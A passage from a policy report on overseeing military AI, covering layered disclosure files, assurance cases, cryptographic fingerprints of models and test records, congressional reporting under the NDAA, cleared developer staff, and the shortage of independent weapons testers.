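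Publication dates can also reveal too much. If the enemy paints stripes on its trucks and the public summary announces a new model version six days later, the enemy learns that the stripes worked. Updating the public layer on a fixed date each year avoids this.

Writing the layers would take a cleared engineer 48 working days a year if the army retrained the model monthly and each of the two shorter versions took two days. The army could save most of that time by rewriting a layer only when something in it has become false or misleading. It would still have to warn allies at once about a newly discovered danger, because an ally that relies on last year's version may be worse off than one that has none and tests the drone itself.

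### Arguments that readers can follow without the evidence

A layered file contains the facts, but readers also need to know why the ministry thinks they are good enough. An assurance case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assurance procedure for the Pentagon. The team works for the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

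Under the procedure, every case supports the same main claim, that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. A programme first writes down the scope, divides the main claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs. It then tests and improves the system until the responsible people accept the argument. Once the system is fielded, the programme monitors it and reopens the argument at regular intervals, after major changes or when new risks appear.

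For the drone, one of the smaller claims might be that it seldom mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle on the roads where the army will use it. The argument for this claim would rest on a secret trial report and a stated assumption that few civilians use those roads. A lawyer who is not allowed to read the report could still see the assumption and question an order to send the drone to a motorway the next day, where many civilians would be driving. An ally could also see that none of the claims covers use in snow.

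The method also combines reviews that specialists normally conduct separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both can approve the robot even though a misleading pattern placed in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. Existing test reports can serve as evidence, so a programme does not have to repeat tests for each office.

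The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who should review the case. Developers set the acceptance criteria with guidance from their own organisation, so a programme could choose lenient reviewers and easy criteria. The paper reports no trial of the framework on a real system and acknowledges that practical use requires more detail.

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser had wrongly endorsed it. A secret assurance case could mislead its readers in the same way, and fewer people would be able to notice.

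### A fingerprint lodged in advance

A reviewer who opens the drone's file in June cannot tell whether someone altered it in May to make it look better after a disputed strike. Cryptographic hashing is an easy way to address this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. There are about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as an existing one.

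The programme would use it as follows:

1. Before fielding, it combines the model, the test record and a long random number, and computes the fingerprint of the whole package.
2. It lodges the fingerprint with a body it does not control, such as an audit office, which records the date.
3. After a disputed strike, a cleared reviewer computes the fingerprint of the package again. If the two match, nobody has altered the model or the record since that date.

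The audit office learns nothing about the drone from the 64-character fingerprint, and the random number prevents anyone from guessing the record behind it. A record that gave only the number of mistakes in 3,000 trials would have just 3,001 possible versions. Without the random number, an enemy who obtained the fingerprint could try them all on a laptop in less than a second.

The computation takes seconds, and the main burden is keeping the package safe for as long as an inquiry might need it. If the programme loses the random number or one version of the model, nobody can verify the fingerprint.

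A matching fingerprint does not prove that the tests were good, because it would still match if the programme had tested the drone only on empty roads or invented the results. The programme could also lodge five test records and later produce only the best one, so the audit office should number the entries and the reviewer should ask to see all of them. The fingerprint also does not prove that the drone flew with the tested model, unless the control station checks the model on board before launch and records that model's fingerprint too.

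The same method works for a layered file. If the programme deposits a separate fingerprint for each layer, an ally can confirm that its version is the original without seeing the secret one, but only someone with access to both layers can confirm that the ally's version is a fair summary of the secret one.

### What Congress receives

Legislators cannot read every file, so American law requires the Pentagon to report certain decisions to the congressional defence committees. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these duties through successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy.

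| Act for fiscal year | What the committees receive | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Decisions on individual weapons |
| 2025 | Yearly reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, including those with waivers | Target-recommendation software |
| 2026 | Notice of each waiver within 30 days; information on legal reviews in the yearly reports | A waiver that outlasts its expected duration |

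The gap in the last row could matter most. Suppose the Pentagon tells Congress that it has waived the senior review for six months, but the waiver is still in force after two years. The law does not expressly require an update, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that the annual reports may omit waivers from earlier years. They suggest requiring notice of every extension and regular updates on open-ended waivers. The 30-day deadline for notifying the committees of a waiver is also long for a drone war. At the rate Ukraine reportedly fired Hornets in summer 2026, an army could launch more than 3,000 drones in that time.

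The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. This threshold keeps the work manageable, but it can exclude classified systems, because compartments are meant to keep the number of users small. A targeting model with 50 cleared users would fall outside the mandatory assessment, even if its recommendations could lead to many deaths.

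Congress may go further in the act for 2027. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and write the senior review into law. Records of near misses are especially useful because they reveal faults before anyone dies. The House draft would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the existing waiver process would survive.

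Neither draft is law, and in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate a common text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). No final act seems to have passed by early December, when the Pentagon was still preparing proposals for Congress on its new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, legislators will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control the committees. Senator Jack Reed, whose bill the Senate draft largely follows, is in line to lead the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

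A new majority may read the reports more critically, but it will still depend on the Pentagon to write them. Committees can pressure the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Legislators could attach the same penalty to late reports on autonomous weapons, which would make the reports arrive on time but would not ensure that they are candid.

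### Developers with clearances

A model's developer may recognise a failure that a military would miss, but in the dispute over Claude, the developer could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Employees with security clearances could look for such failures if the military let them examine some of the model's use. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in late February 2026, it said it would deploy its models through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and have cleared staff "in the loop". That could mean staff read suspicious exchanges as they happen or receive a summary once a month.

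The arrangement gives the army faster repairs and lets the company learn how its model fails in conditions it could not simulate. But an employee who sees a classified failure may be unable to describe it to the uncleared colleague who knows how to fix it. And because the government can withdraw the employee's clearance and the company has a commercial interest in keeping its customer happy, the employee is better placed to find faults than to act as a check on the army.

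Limiting what these employees see and do can address the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might interfere in an operation. They could receive a report that the model confused ambulances with supply trucks in 14 of 600 cases, with the place, unit and mission left out, and have no way to switch the model off. The report would be enough to start a repair, but it would not show whether the army was keeping to the contract's limits on use. To check that, the company would need to know the purpose of the work.

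### Reusing records to approve counter-drone weapons

These records take time to produce, and the Pentagon has decided that delays in approving counter-drone equipment are a serious danger. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up these approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must now use existing test results, safety measures and clearances from other units or federal agencies when commanders face the same threat. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

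If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so that units can use the equipment while others complete the long-term documentation. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

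The reason is a recent surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Repeating tests also wastes time. If 12 bases want the same jammer and each spends 30 working days testing it, the total is 360 days, whereas one full test and a two-day local check at each base would take 54. The rule also gives units a reason to keep good records, because a clear file can speed up approval for the unit that wrote it and for every unit after it.

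This sharing also spreads mistakes. If the first test missed a fault, 12 bases have the fault, and nobody runs a second full test that might reveal it. A jammer that worked safely in an empty desert may also disrupt aircraft navigation beside a city airport, so "the same use case" has to include the surroundings. Checking only what differs locally, such as nearby air traffic, would preserve most of the saving.

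Interim approvals could also become permanent. The memo allows them to be time-limited but, as reported, does not require an expiry date in every case, and a unit that already has its equipment has little reason to finish the paperwork. An automatic expiry after, say, 90 days would give it a reason. Officials who are unsure also have an incentive to approve, because a refusal requires a signed explanation and goes on record as a risk, while press accounts mention no equivalent for an approval.

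The corrected memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, instead of the deputy general counsel named in the earlier version. The reviews therefore pass through a body whose job is to get the equipment into use before they reach the general counsel.

For counter-drone weapons, the trade-off seems reasonable overall, since the target is usually a machine and a base without defences is in real danger. It would be much harder to justify if the Pentagon extended the same rules to drones that attack occupied vehicles.

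### Letting AI mark the pages

Layered files require someone to classify every item, and the Pentagon is already far behind with its existing papers. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have always made.

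An Air Force notice in August described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, a person would need about 4.7 million hours, or more than 2,700 working years, to clear it. Software could also check combinations of facts that security officers have no time to examine, such as the camera figures that reveal how late the drone recognises a vehicle.

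But if the software wrongly released even one page in 1,000, it would leak 140,000 pages from the backlog alone. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Lawrence that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an enemy could piece together secrets from individually harmless documents. Overcautious settings would avoid these leaks but reproduce the over-classification that the trial is meant to reduce. A person could approve each decision, though automation bias would weaken that check.

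For the drone's file, it would be sensible for the software to propose what to move into the allies' version and for a person to check each proposed item. Items the software keeps secret also need checking, because nobody outside the programme can object to the withholding of a page they do not know exists. The trial could measure both wrongful release and wrongful withholding by including documents whose correct classification a panel of experts has already settled.

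### Too few reviewers, and too close

Nearly all of these adaptations need people with clearances, technical skill and the freedom to object, and it is reasonable to doubt that there are enough of them. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons, independently of the programmes that build them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would also task it with checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

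If those 46 people each worked 1,700 hours a year and spent a tenth of that on AI, each of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects would get about 26 hours of their time a year, or roughly three working days. A reviewer could read a summary and ask some questions in that time, but could not examine 3,000 trials. The office could concentrate on the most dangerous systems and leave the rest to the services' own testers, who are less independent.

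The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central repository of the country's test facilities and authority for regional test hubs. These measures could shorten the wait for a test range, but they would not supply more people who can tell a programme's managers that their drone has failed.

The shortage is partly a political choice. The administration requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. One-thousandth of that, $55 million, would pay for 220 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, although recruiting and vetting them would take time.

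An annex to the European Defence Agency white paper recommends a review at every stage of development, starting with the original idea, and careful version records for code, models and data. This is an efficient way to find faults early. At the first experiments, however, the review panel consists only of members of the research team and technical reviewers from the military customer. They know the project and already have access to it, but they also want it to succeed, and money would not make them independent. The Nimrod inquiry showed that even an outside adviser can approve a bad safety case.

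A legislature can reduce this dependence by appointing some reviewers itself, giving them fixed terms and guaranteeing them a way to report privately to a committee. It can also have an audit office test the reviewers with planted errors, such as a trial record that omits snow, just as an army can test its analysts. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the ministry should stop describing the drone as independently tested, because allies and legislators who cannot read the full file will rely on that description.
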